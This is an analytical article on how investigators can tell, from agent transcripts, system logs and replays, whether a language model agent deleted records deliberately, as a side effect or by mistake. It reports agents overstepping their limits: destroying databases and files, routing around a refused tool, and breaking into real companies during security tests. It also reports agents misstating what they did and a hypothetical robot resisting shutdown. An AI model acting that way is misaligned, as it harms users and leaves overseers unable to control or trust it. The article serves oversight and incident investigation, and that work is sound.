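# Inferring the Goals of Language Model Agents from Their Tool Use

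## Tool calls, logs and the questions asked of them

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, software trained to produce text, chooses actions for other software to carry out. Most agents in wide use today do programming work. Products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again when the tests fail. They change the machines they work on and leave records of what they did. If a change turns out to be harmful or puzzling, someone has to infer from those records what the agent was doing and why. This is hard because a file, for example, may be missing because the agent removed it on purpose, because the agent made a mistake, or because of something unrelated to the agent.

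### The agent loop

A language model only writes text. A second program, the harness, turns it into an agent. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model receives the user's task and descriptions of the available tools. It can then write a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "replace this line in that file". The harness carries out the request, feeds the result back and runs the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, until the task is finished or the user stops it.

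Many agents also write some reasoning before each call, text that researchers call the chain of thought. Yao and colleagues formalised this alternation of thought, action and observation in 2023 under the name ReAct. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal agents, credits the pattern with making self-correction possible, since a result that contradicts the agent's expectation can enter the next thought and redirect the work. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, write a complete run as a list of triples:

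(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)

Here t is a thought, a is the action that follows it and r is the action's result. Each triple depends on the ones before it. In MiniMax-M2, a model built for agent work, each new stretch of reasoning depends on all the earlier reasoning, actions and results, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). An error message at step 3 may therefore cause an odd call at step 40.

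Suppose a company has a build server, a machine that compiles its software, and the disk is almost full. An engineer tells an agent to free some space. The log of the run, invented here, has five lines:

| Line | Reasoning text | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The disk is nearly full. Find out what uses the space. | Measure disk use | 960 of 1,000 GB in use |
| 2 | Look at the biggest folders first. | List the largest folders | Old builds 310 GB, package cache 120 GB, audit 40 GB |
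| 3 | These can all be regenerated. | Delete 214 folders (the log keeps only the first 20 names) | Finished, no errors |
| 4 | Check that it worked. | Measure disk use | 610 of 1,000 GB in use |
| 5 | Task complete. | None. Message to the engineer: "Freed 350 GB by removing old build output." | None |

The next morning the engineer finds that the audit folder, which held the record of who did what on the server, is gone.

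At least four explanations fit these five lines. A scheduled clean-up job may have removed the audit folder in the same few minutes. The agent may have deleted it by accident while deleting something else, for instance because one of the 214 folders contained a link into it. The agent may have listed it for deletion because it took it for a cache, which holds copies that software can fetch or compute again. Or the agent may have deleted it to get rid of the records. Line 4 helps slightly. The old builds came to 310 GB and disk use fell by 350 GB, so the audit folder was probably gone by then, but either the clean-up job or the agent could have freed the other 40 GB.

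### What tools change

A chatbot's answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, but a tool call takes effect as soon as the harness executes it. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) relays an account written that April by Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS. According to Crane, an agent on a routine task deleted the company's database and then the backups in nine seconds without asking for confirmation, and it produced an explanation only when someone asked afterwards.

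Most harnesses try to bring the user back into the decision by asking for approval before an action. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents misused their access to files or could have done so. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In another 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. People post reports like these when something has gone wrong, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how often approval fails. They do show that a user's approval is weak evidence that anyone foresaw what the command would do.

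The other change is that each result shapes the next call, so misreading one result can lead to errors in the rest of the run. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled the links between thoughts, actions and results by hand in 120 runs of three older programming agents. Their label "misinterpretation" covers cases such as an agent thinking a bug is fixed after a test has failed. Results can also carry unintended information. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents go along with harmful requests, error messages exposed a folder path containing the word "benchmark", a sign to the model that it was being tested. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that researchers discovered this only later. Anyone who read only the model's messages and tool calls, and not the results, would have missed this possible reason for its behaviour.

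### What the records hold and omit

The transcript records one run: the instructions, the tool calls and their results, and the reasoning text if the harness keeps it. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on a disk. They found that it stores each tool call with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier, and stores the result under the same identifier with a flag for errors. These records are very good for working out who did what and in which order.

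The log is less useful for working out what text the model received. OpenClaw does not save the full text that it assembles for the model at each step. The agent's memory files may have changed since the incident, and in a long session the harness replaces older material with a summary. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in tests of agents, where instructions come partly from the test, partly from the harness and partly from the company that supplies the model. The record of the tool calls may also be incomplete. K-Dense BYOK, a research assistant that keeps an unusually careful log, stores only a shortened preview of any tool arguments longer than 4 kilobytes (*K-Dense BYOK*, 2026). Line 3 of the invented log was shortened in a similar way. The log dropped 194 names, and a reader can't tell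 whether the audit folder's name was among them.

Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's intent often appears in its chain of thought before any action reflects it. But a harness can store only what the model's provider sends. Gruber and Hilgert report that the providers of current Claude and Gemini models return summaries of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, though they found the summaries from one Gemini model informative. In other cases, the harness may keep no reasoning at all. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but less consistently keep reasoning or the permissions under which an agent acted. When reasoning is missing, some tools reconstruct a plausible version from the agent's inputs and outputs. This version is a guess about the run, and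 an investigator should keep it separate from the evidence.

The server keeps its own logs, independent of the agent, which can list the programs that ran and the files each one touched. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that monitoring tools on the agent's side cannot trace what happens once a command starts other programs, while tools on the system's side can follow all of those programs but cannot distinguish an agent writing an analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. On the build server, line 3 is a single call in the transcript, but a system log could show many thousands of deletions, each tied to the process that made it, provided somebody had switched that logging on and the entries survive. Some logs are kept only briefly, and OpenClaw's clean-up routine removes OpenClaw's runtime logs once they are more than 24 hours old. In the invented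 case, the missing folder is itself one of the records the engineer would have wanted to consult.

Snapshots of the files before and after a command come closest to showing what it did. *K-Dense BYOK* relies on them because the text of a command does not reveal its effects. The program compares the working folder before and after, and computes a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if one character of the file changes. Its limits include a maximum of 20,000 files per comparison. A bigger weakness is that ordinary snapshots mix the changes of everyone who was writing to the disk at the time, which makes it hard to tell who did what. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that runs an agent's commands on a separate layer and by default takes a snapshot after every command. If the build server had used it, the engineer could have seen whether the deletion in line 3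 also removed the audit folder, but not why.

### Four questions

People who ask "did the AI destroy the evidence?" tend to be asking four questions at once: whether the agent caused the change, whether it was acting toward a goal, which goal that was, and whether it intended or at least foresaw the effect. An answer to one of these can leave the next unanswered.

Attribution means establishing which process caused a change. Gruber and Hilgert recommend building a factual record of what the agent did, and when, before anyone tries to explain it. Even this step can go wrong in ways that ordinary investigations don't prepare people for. OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs that belong to the agent, so finding that a scheduled job deleted the audit folder does not clear the agent. The investigator still needs to find out who created the job. An agent can also hand work to sub-agents, whose transcripts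 show the parent agent's instructions as if a user had typed them.

Even if the server's logs prove that the agent's own command did it, it is still an open question whether the agent was acting toward a goal, in the sense of choosing its actions for their consequences. Zheng and colleagues watched a research agent call a search tool with faulty arguments, receive an error and then keep repeating the same failing call. It was clear which process made the calls, but much less clear that the agent repeated them for a purpose. The agent on the build server might likewise have run a stock clean-up routine that it would have applied to any server, full or empty.

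Suppose that the agent did choose its actions for their consequences. In several of the reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered, a harness refused an agent access to a file through one tool, and the agent reached the file through another. Switching tools after a refusal looks like the pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't reveal which goal. An agent that persists in deleting the audit folder may be trying to free 40 GB of space or to remove those particular records, and both goals lead to the same behaviour that night. Kirgis and colleagues give a milder example of the same problem, in which an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or may have copied the fix from the project's later history.

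Labels in incident studies do not establish an agent's goal. Zhong and colleagues put 76 of their 290 reports under "wrong goal", 50 under "wrong scope" and 27 under "incorrect tool use", with some overlap. The "wrong goal" reports include one in which an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. The action did not match the request, but this does not show what the agent was pursuing or whether it had misread the request.

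Finally, even if the agent wanted only to free disk space, it may have known what the audit folder held and deleted it anyway for the 40 GB, or it may never have noticed that the deletion would include the folder. The difference affects blame and what a developer should fix. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent testing a script that was supposed to refuse dangerous deletions. The test correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but its clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. On the developer's account, the cause and the purpose are both clear, and everything points to an accident. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case similar to the "swept up" story, in which an agent clearing out a test copy followed links into the live files and deleted 48,218 of them.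 That report rests on a single Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

An agent's behavior after it causes damage is ambiguous evidence of whether it foresaw the damage. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' study that reveal the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% made false statements about it. The researchers call these statements lies, and some may be, but an agent that had misread its own results would also report success. Their experiment with YoloFS offers some support for honest error. They gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects and showed them what each command had changed. In 8 of the tasks, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes seemed to the agents to fit the task.

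The agent may also have had a motive to delete the audit logs without having deleted them. For example, it may have wanted them gone but found that the scheduled job had already removed them.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

When several explanations fit the same records, rereading the records won't show which is right. The engineer can instead copy the server as it stood, switch off the scheduled job and run the agent again. This is an intervention, which means setting one part of a system by hand to see what else changes. It is more reliable than searching old logs for nights when the job happened not to run, because those nights may have been unusual in other ways. For example, the job may skip nights without new builds, and those may also be the nights when nobody sends an agent to clean the disk. Gruber and Hilgert used a similar method to study OpenClaw. They performed one action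 at a time in a virtual machine, copied the disk before and after, filtered out the background noise and listed what had changed.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different, such as "if the job had been off that night, the folder would still be there." Nobody can observe that alternative night, but interventions on a copy supply evidence about it. The evidence is imperfect because, as Gruber and Hilgert stress, a language model given the same inputs may make different choices. If the folder survives nine of ten re-runs with the job switched off, the engineer has learned how such runs tend to go and has good reason to suspect the job, but she cannot be certain what would have happened that night.

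An investigator can use the same tools for questions other than cause. She can leave the job off and fill the audit folder with worthless files of the same total size, clearly labelled as worthless. If the agent deletes the real records about as often as the junk, it probably didn't choose the folder because of the records' content. If it deletes the records but spares the junk, disk space is no longer a good explanation.

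## Deliberate action, side effect and mistake, and why the difference matters

Even if the engineer proves that the agent's own command deleted the audit folder, she still needs to know whether the agent destroyed the records deliberately, as a side effect of pursuing another goal, or by mistake. A fix that works on a confused agent may not stop one that is trying to destroy the records.

### Four ways to lose the audit folder

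Suppose an agent deletes a folder of audit records, which frees 40 GB. If it did so to get rid of the records, it intended their loss, and the action was deliberate. If it only wanted the space but knew what the folder held, the loss was a foreseen side effect. If it was deleting an old build and a link there led the command into the audit folder, the loss was an unforeseen side effect. If it mistook the folder for a cache, it deleted the folder it meant to delete but acted on a false belief.

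*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a foreseen side effect with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would light the fire whether or not the car burned. If the insurer paid him without a fire, he would leave the garage alone. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

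Beliefs matter just as much in an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. An agent could likewise want the audit records gone and then destroy them by accident, through a link it never noticed. Evidence that the agent had a motive and proof that it destroyed the records are not enough to show that it acted on that motive.

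A different way of dividing these cases asks what the agent knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, treats misalignment and mistakes as separate areas of risk. An action is misaligned if the agent knew that it went against what its user or developer wanted. It is a mistake if the agent did not realise that it would do harm or that anyone would object. This line does not coincide with the line between intended effects and side effects:

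| Why the agent deleted the folder | Loss of the records | Misaligned action or mistake |
|---|---|---|
| To get rid of the records, knowing the engineer wanted them | Intended | Misaligned action |
| To get rid of the records, because an outdated note said the company wanted them destroyed | Intended | Mistake |
| For the 40 GB, knowing that the engineer wanted the records | Foreseen side effect | Misaligned action |
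| It didn't choose to: a link led the command there | Unforeseen side effect | Mistake |
| It took the folder for a cache | Unforeseen, because of a false belief | Mistake |

The agent in the third row doesn't want the records gone and might even prefer to keep them, but it has knowingly overridden the engineer's wishes. A developer who looks only for agents that want to cause harm will miss it. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which requires that the person wanted the result, from indirect intent, which also covers side effects that were almost certain. Ward and colleagues cite the example of someone who bombs a plane for the insurance payout on the aircraft and so indirectly intends the deaths of the passengers. Their own definition covers only direct intent, so an agent isn't excused just because the definition classes a loss as a side effect.

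### A formal test of intention

Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them. Ward and colleagues use this idea to define intention. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

The formal version uses a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision. Others depend partly on chance, and others, called utilities, measure how good the result is for the agent. The model describes the world as the agent believes it to be, which is how beliefs enter the definition. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing. A setting, e, fixes everything that chance decides. An agent that follows π intentionally causes outcomes O in setting e if three conditions hold:

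1. O belongs to some set of outcomes Y, which may be O itself or may be larger. Each outcome in Y comes with a set of settings, together called W, and for the outcomes in O these include e.
2. Some alternative policy π̂ would do at least as well if, in the settings W, the outcomes in Y came out as they do under π:

   E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π̂, with Y as under π in W]

3. Nothing in Y or W is superfluous. No smaller selection satisfies the inequality.

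E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The left side is what the agent expects from the policy it chose. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y happened anyway. The third condition keeps side effects out of Y. Without it, one could add Alice's car to Y alongside Bob's insurance money, and the inequality would still hold.

The settings handle cases where the agent gets what it wants by luck. Suppose the agent knows that on some nights the scheduled job deletes the audit folder whatever the agent does. On those nights the agent does not intentionally cause the deletion, however much it wants the folder gone. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome.

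We can apply the test to the build server using numbers. Two routes free enough disk space, but only one deletes the audit folder. Each tool call subtracts 1 from a route's score. The scores below leave out the value of the freed space because it is the same on both routes.

| Agent | Value of removal | Calls on deleting route | Calls on sparing route | Score, deleting | Score, sparing | Score, sparing, if the folder goes anyway |
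|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the records gone | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 9 |
| Doesn't care about the records | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Wants the records gone, and deleting is quicker | 10 | 1 | 4 | 9 | −4 | 6 |

All three agents choose the deleting route. If the folder were certain to be removed anyway, the agent in the top row would switch to the sparing route, which would score 9 against 6 for the deleting route. Only the removal made the three extra calls worthwhile, so the agent intended it. The agent in the middle row would choose the deleting route either way. It took that route to save calls, and the removal was a side effect. The removal would still be a side effect if the agent mildly preferred to keep the records. If removal were worth −2 to it, the deleting route would score −3 and the sparing route −4, so it would still delete them.

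The bottom row shows how the simple test can miss an intention. This agent wants the records gone, but it would choose the deleting route even if they were guaranteed to go anyway, because the sparing route would still score 6 against the deleting route's 9. The deleting route also takes fewer calls, and that is enough reason to choose it. The full definition handles this by allowing a set of outcomes. If the records go anyway and the sparing route also takes a single call, the two routes tie at 9. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so the smallest set that works contains both, and the agent intended both to remove the records and to save calls. An investigator who tests one reason at a time could wrongly conclude that the agent did not intend to remove the records.

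### What the answer depends on

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which Ward and colleagues built on, makes the same comparison, but in two steps. An agent intends to affect a variable, such as whether a patient lives, if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had the variable already been settled. It intends a particular value of that variable if that value is the best for it among those it thinks possible. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient survives, and intends survival, even if the patient dies.

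Ward and colleagues object to the second step. Their example is a recommendation system that tries to keep people watching. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the system its best results, though it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the older definition, the system intends the watching that happens while users sleep, because that is the best outcome it considers possible, but not the watching it causes. Under the newer definition, it intends only the watching it causes.

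Both accounts compare the action with a chosen set of alternatives, and the result can depend on which alternatives are chosen. In the table above, the alternative is the other route. Since that route also frees disk space, the comparison can't show that the agent intended to free space. If the middle agent's alternative is instead to do nothing, and free space is worth 20, then deleting scores 19. Doing nothing scores 20 if the space becomes free anyway, and 0 if only the folder disappears. By this comparison, the agent intended to free space, and the loss of the records is still a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest the default action, often doing nothing, as a natural comparison, but they also allow others, such as the choice that society regards as moral.

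The choice of variables also affects which outcomes count as intended. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where hitting a man will stop it. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts it intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, that person intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

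An agent that deletes the audit folder to free up 40 GB raises the same difficulty. It intends to delete the folder, because that is how it frees the space. Whether it intends to destroy the records depends on whether the model represents "the space is free" and "the records are gone" as separate variables. Separate variables seem right here, since the agent could have freed the space and kept the records by moving them to another disk. But if the agent never considered doing that, someone could reasonably disagree.

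### From definitions to behaviour

Nobody can observe an agent's utilities in a log, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that needs only behaviour. It is based on whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is fixed by intervention. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent makes the best possible choice under every intervention, and follows its original policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative. Real agents meet these conditions only approximately, at best.

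The behavioural test has a clear result in CoinRun, a video game in which a program learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always was. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its run. A version trained with coins in many places did change course.

Language models are harder to test because the intervention often has to go into the text they read. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make the explosive. The researchers offer two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were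 for until the added sentence named the explosive. Or it may have recognized this from the start, and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The original translation was a mistake if the first explanation is right, but may not have been if the second is.

The engineer could make the same error. If she re-runs the agent with a note saying that the audit folder will be deleted tonight in any case, the agent also learns from the note that the folder exists and that someone cares about it. A change in its behaviour might come from that information rather than from what the agent wanted.

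### Why the response depends on the reason

Suppose the engineer blocks the one-call route the agent used. An agent that wants the records gone still has a motive to find another way to delete them. An eight-call route would score 10 − 8 = 2, against −1 for leaving the folder alone, and any deleting route of up to ten calls would be better than leaving it alone. The indifferent agent has no such motive, so it uses the four-call route that spares the folder, unless it finds a shorter one that happens to delete it. For an agent that mistook the folder for a cache, an error message showing what the folder contains may be enough, just as the agents in the YoloFS experiment usually undid the damage once they could see it.

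An agent's persistence after being blocked is weak evidence of a motive, because the agent may be treating the refusal as a technical fault while trying to finish its task.

The reason for a deletion also helps predict what the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that wants no record of its actions might interfere with records on other machines, including small records that free no space when deleted. An agent that cares only about space will delete whatever is large. If the agent deleted files because it missed a link, the developer should expect the same accident in other folders with links. An agent can also intend something as a means to its goal, and that intention can carry over to other tasks. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that resists being switched off because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. It intends to stay on, although nobody gave it that goal, and the same intention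 would help it in almost any other task.

A developer who mistakes an accident for deliberate action may spend weeks retraining a model to remove a goal it never had, delay a useful product, and leave the faulty clean-up command in place. The opposite mistake can do more harm. The developer fixes one command, considers the matter closed, and runs the same model on thousands of other machines, where it still has the goal and may pursue it in other ways.

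How sure a developer should be before treating an incident as a sign of a motive depends on the losses from the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that there was a motive, M the loss from missing it and F the loss from a false alarm. Treating the incident as a warning has the lower expected loss when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M). If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. The threshold also depends on how the developer would respond to the warning. A small probability justifies a closer look at the transcript, which takes little effort, but withdrawing a model from use needs better evidence because the loss is much larger if the alarm is false.

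### How often agents knowingly overstep

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has tried to collect cases in which agents knowingly did the wrong thing. Its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, begun for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each incident for overreach, how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Twenty-five incidents involve both. In 5, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

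METR describes the agents as acting "deliberately", but its scale for overreach measures what they knew. An agent that overrode a restriction just to finish its task would qualify. The catalogue therefore lists misaligned actions, but can't show how often an agent wanted the harm itself.

The collection also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own capability tests, where staff found more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating and picked the most interesting cases after a quick review. Another 24 come from a language model agent's search of public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Two companies supplied the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may simply reflect how much it publishes. METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, which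 makes the collection more relevant to ordinary use, and it believes that most of the public cases happened during real work.

The grading has weaknesses. METR sorts incidents into four levels by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its level, although 7 of the incidents involve that same model. Many public descriptions are too short to make it easy to judge what an agent knew. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or chose not to report much worse incidents. Still, the 44 cases show that agents from several developers have acted against their users' wishes in ways that METR, based on the available evidence, did not consider honest errors.

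### Did the models know their targets were real?

A set of break-ins shows how much the difference between a deliberate action and a mistake can depend on what a model believed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected.

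In all six runs, the model meant to break in to get the hidden text. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The runs differ in what the models believed about their targets.

Four of the runs were by Claude Opus 4.7, all against one real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. The model obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to its written reasoning, it eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. If it believed this, it wrongly thought it had permission, and those two runs look like mistakes. Anthropic gives the same explanation for every run in which a model recognised a real system and continued, but its detailed account supports this for only two of these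 four. The other two could be misaligned actions, or the model could have made the same assumption without writing it down.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry without targeting any particular company. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the certificates that secured its connections and took the computers' date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. The model never returned to the question, and when automated scanners started to install the package, it took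 them for part of the test.

The model acted on a false belief, but it had access to the truth and reasoned itself out of accepting it. A false belief that happens to let a model take the next step toward its goal is more suspicious than an ordinary misreading. Anthropic considers the lengths to which the model went to publish the package less than ideal, whatever the model believed, and plans more training on this.

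In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, assuming that everything it found was simulated. It later noticed that the computer was in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Its behaviour changed just after its belief did, as one would expect if the false belief had been keeping the attack going. This is better evidence of a mistake than the model's earlier statements alone, but it comes from a single run, and Anthropic warns that six runs from three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

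All of this rests on Anthropic's reading of its own transcripts, and the company has an interest in its conclusion that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. When it disclosed the incidents, it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

### When the harm is severe whatever the motive

The organisations that Claude broke into had the same problem whether the model was confused or indifferent, so a developer's first response should be to the damage, whatever the agent's reasons. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, before it had identified the three incidents. Waiting to find out what the models had believed would have been reckless.

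Formal accounts of blame support the objection as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define how blameworthy an action is without mentioning intention. They take the amount by which the action raised the probability of the harm, compared with an alternative, and reduce it if the alternative would have been costly:

blame = (increase in probability) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost counts as an excuse. Suppose the quick clean-up was certain to destroy the audit records, while a careful one would have carried a 5% risk and taken three more calls. With N at 30, the blame is 0.95 × 27/30, or about 0.86, whether or not the agent wanted the records gone. The probabilities also need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who sincerely thinks a drug is safe because he was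 too lazy to read the warnings, and they judge him by what he should have known. By the same standard, Mythos 5's early recognition of the danger would count against it.

But after the first response, the developer has to decide what to change, and the damage alone is a poor guide to that. Anthropic thinks that a prompt stating clearly which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That is a sensible fix if the model mistook real companies for part of the test, but it offers much less protection if the model knows a target is off limits and carries on. Controls that work regardless of the model's motives, such as actually cutting off the internet connection, help in both cases. A developer who can't tell the cases apart should start with those controls, although they protect only the environments where someone has remembered to install them.

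METR has proposed that developers routinely investigate such questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR made the proposal in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Companies would log every incident in which an agent clearly violated its users' or developers' intentions, and examine the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. Investigators would mainly try to establish which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

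Investigators would ask which models took part in the incident, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have gone further under other circumstances. They would also ask whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for comparable incidents. It also suggests that the most thorough investigations remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

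A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing narrower findings first. METR asks for much more access than companies usually grant, but there is a partial precedent. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI provided about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the raw chain of thought, for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

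## Tracing a change in a system to a tool call

Before the engineer can ask why the agent deleted the audit folder, she has to find out whether it did. The folder was still on the server at line 2 of the log, and it was gone by morning. She has to identify the process that removed it and then find what started that process, which may or may not have been a tool call.

### Working back from the missing folder

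She first compares a snapshot of the disk from before the run with one from the next morning. Suppose 215 folders have disappeared, counting a folder and everything inside it as one. According to line 3, the agent deleted 214. If the agent had listed the audit folder among its 214, the totals would probably match, so the extra folder suggests that it didn't. Either the scheduled job removed the folder or the agent's command followed a link into it, and she can't determine which from the snapshots.

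Next she lists every process that had permission to delete the folder. On this server, these are the agent's commands, the scheduled job and anything an administrator ran, but no administrator logged in that night.

Then she matches times and identifiers. Every running program has a process number, and a good system log also records which program started it. She puts the relevant entries next to the transcript:

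| Time | Record | Process | Started by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:14:03 | Transcript | – | – | Line 3's call begins |
| 22:14:04 | System log | 5120 | Harness | Deletes the first old build |
| 22:15:00 | System log | 5177 | Scheduler | Clean-up job begins |
| 22:15:20 | System log | 5177 | Scheduler | Deletes the audit folder |
| 22:16:41 | Transcript | – | – | Line 3's call returns "Finished, no errors" |

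Process 5177 removed the folder, and the scheduler started that process. Going by the clock alone, she would blame the agent, because the folder disappeared while line 3 was running. If the entry for the audit folder had shown process 5120 instead of 5177, the agent's command would have removed the folder and she could rule out the job. She has to check start times as well as process numbers, because operating systems reuse the numbers. Clocks on different machines may also disagree by a few seconds.

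She still doesn't know why the job deleted the folder. Suppose the job runs once a week and deletes every folder named in a list. If an administrator added the audit folder to the list that afternoon, the agent had no part in the loss. But if an agent added it three days earlier while tidying up some settings, a tool call did lead to the loss, and it is recorded in a transcript nobody has opened. To find out, she traces which call wrote the list, which process read it, and what that process then deleted. If an agent did make the earlier change, she would have missed that run by checking only the few minutes around the deletion.

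Finally, she tests the link. She restores the earlier snapshot on an isolated copy of the server and carries out the recorded commands again without line 3. No language model takes part in this replay, so it shows what the commands do and leaves aside what the agent might have chosen. She then tries it with line 3 but without the job. The results depend on what deletes the folder:

| What she replays | Only the job deletes it | Only the command deletes it | Either is enough | Both are needed |
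|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and command | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Job without command | Gone | Survives | Gone | Survives |
| Command without job | Survives | Gone | Gone | Survives |

If either the agent's call or the job was enough to delete the folder, leaving out only the call would mislead her. The folder would still disappear, so the call would seem to have made no difference, and testing the job the same way would give the same result. She needs to establish that each was sufficient, then check the system log to see which reached the folder first. Both might be needed if, for example, the job spares folders with a "keep" label and the agent's command had removed the labels. In that case neither the job nor the agent is the sole cause, and she could prevent a repeat by changing either.

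A replay also needs the complete command. The transcript kept only 20 of the 214 names, so unless another record has the other 194, she can only replay the command with guesses in their place. Sometimes an investigator can't rebuild the environment either. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) re-creates agent incidents on an offline network, but tests only the first step of the Hugging Face intrusion because the second depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure.

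Tracing a change to a tool call is harder when several agents share a machine, because their calls overlap in time and one agent may act on a file that another has written. If agent A writes in a note that the audit folder is obsolete and agent B then deletes the folder, the system log will correctly show that B's process deleted it, even though the mistake may have been A's.

### When the agent uses a developer's account

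The process numbers identified the source of the change because the harness and the scheduler had started different processes. The records are often less clear on a developer's laptop, where the agent usually runs under the developer's account, inside programs the developer opened. Ordinary security software records the account, the program and the command, and these can look the same whether the developer typed the command or the agent issued it.

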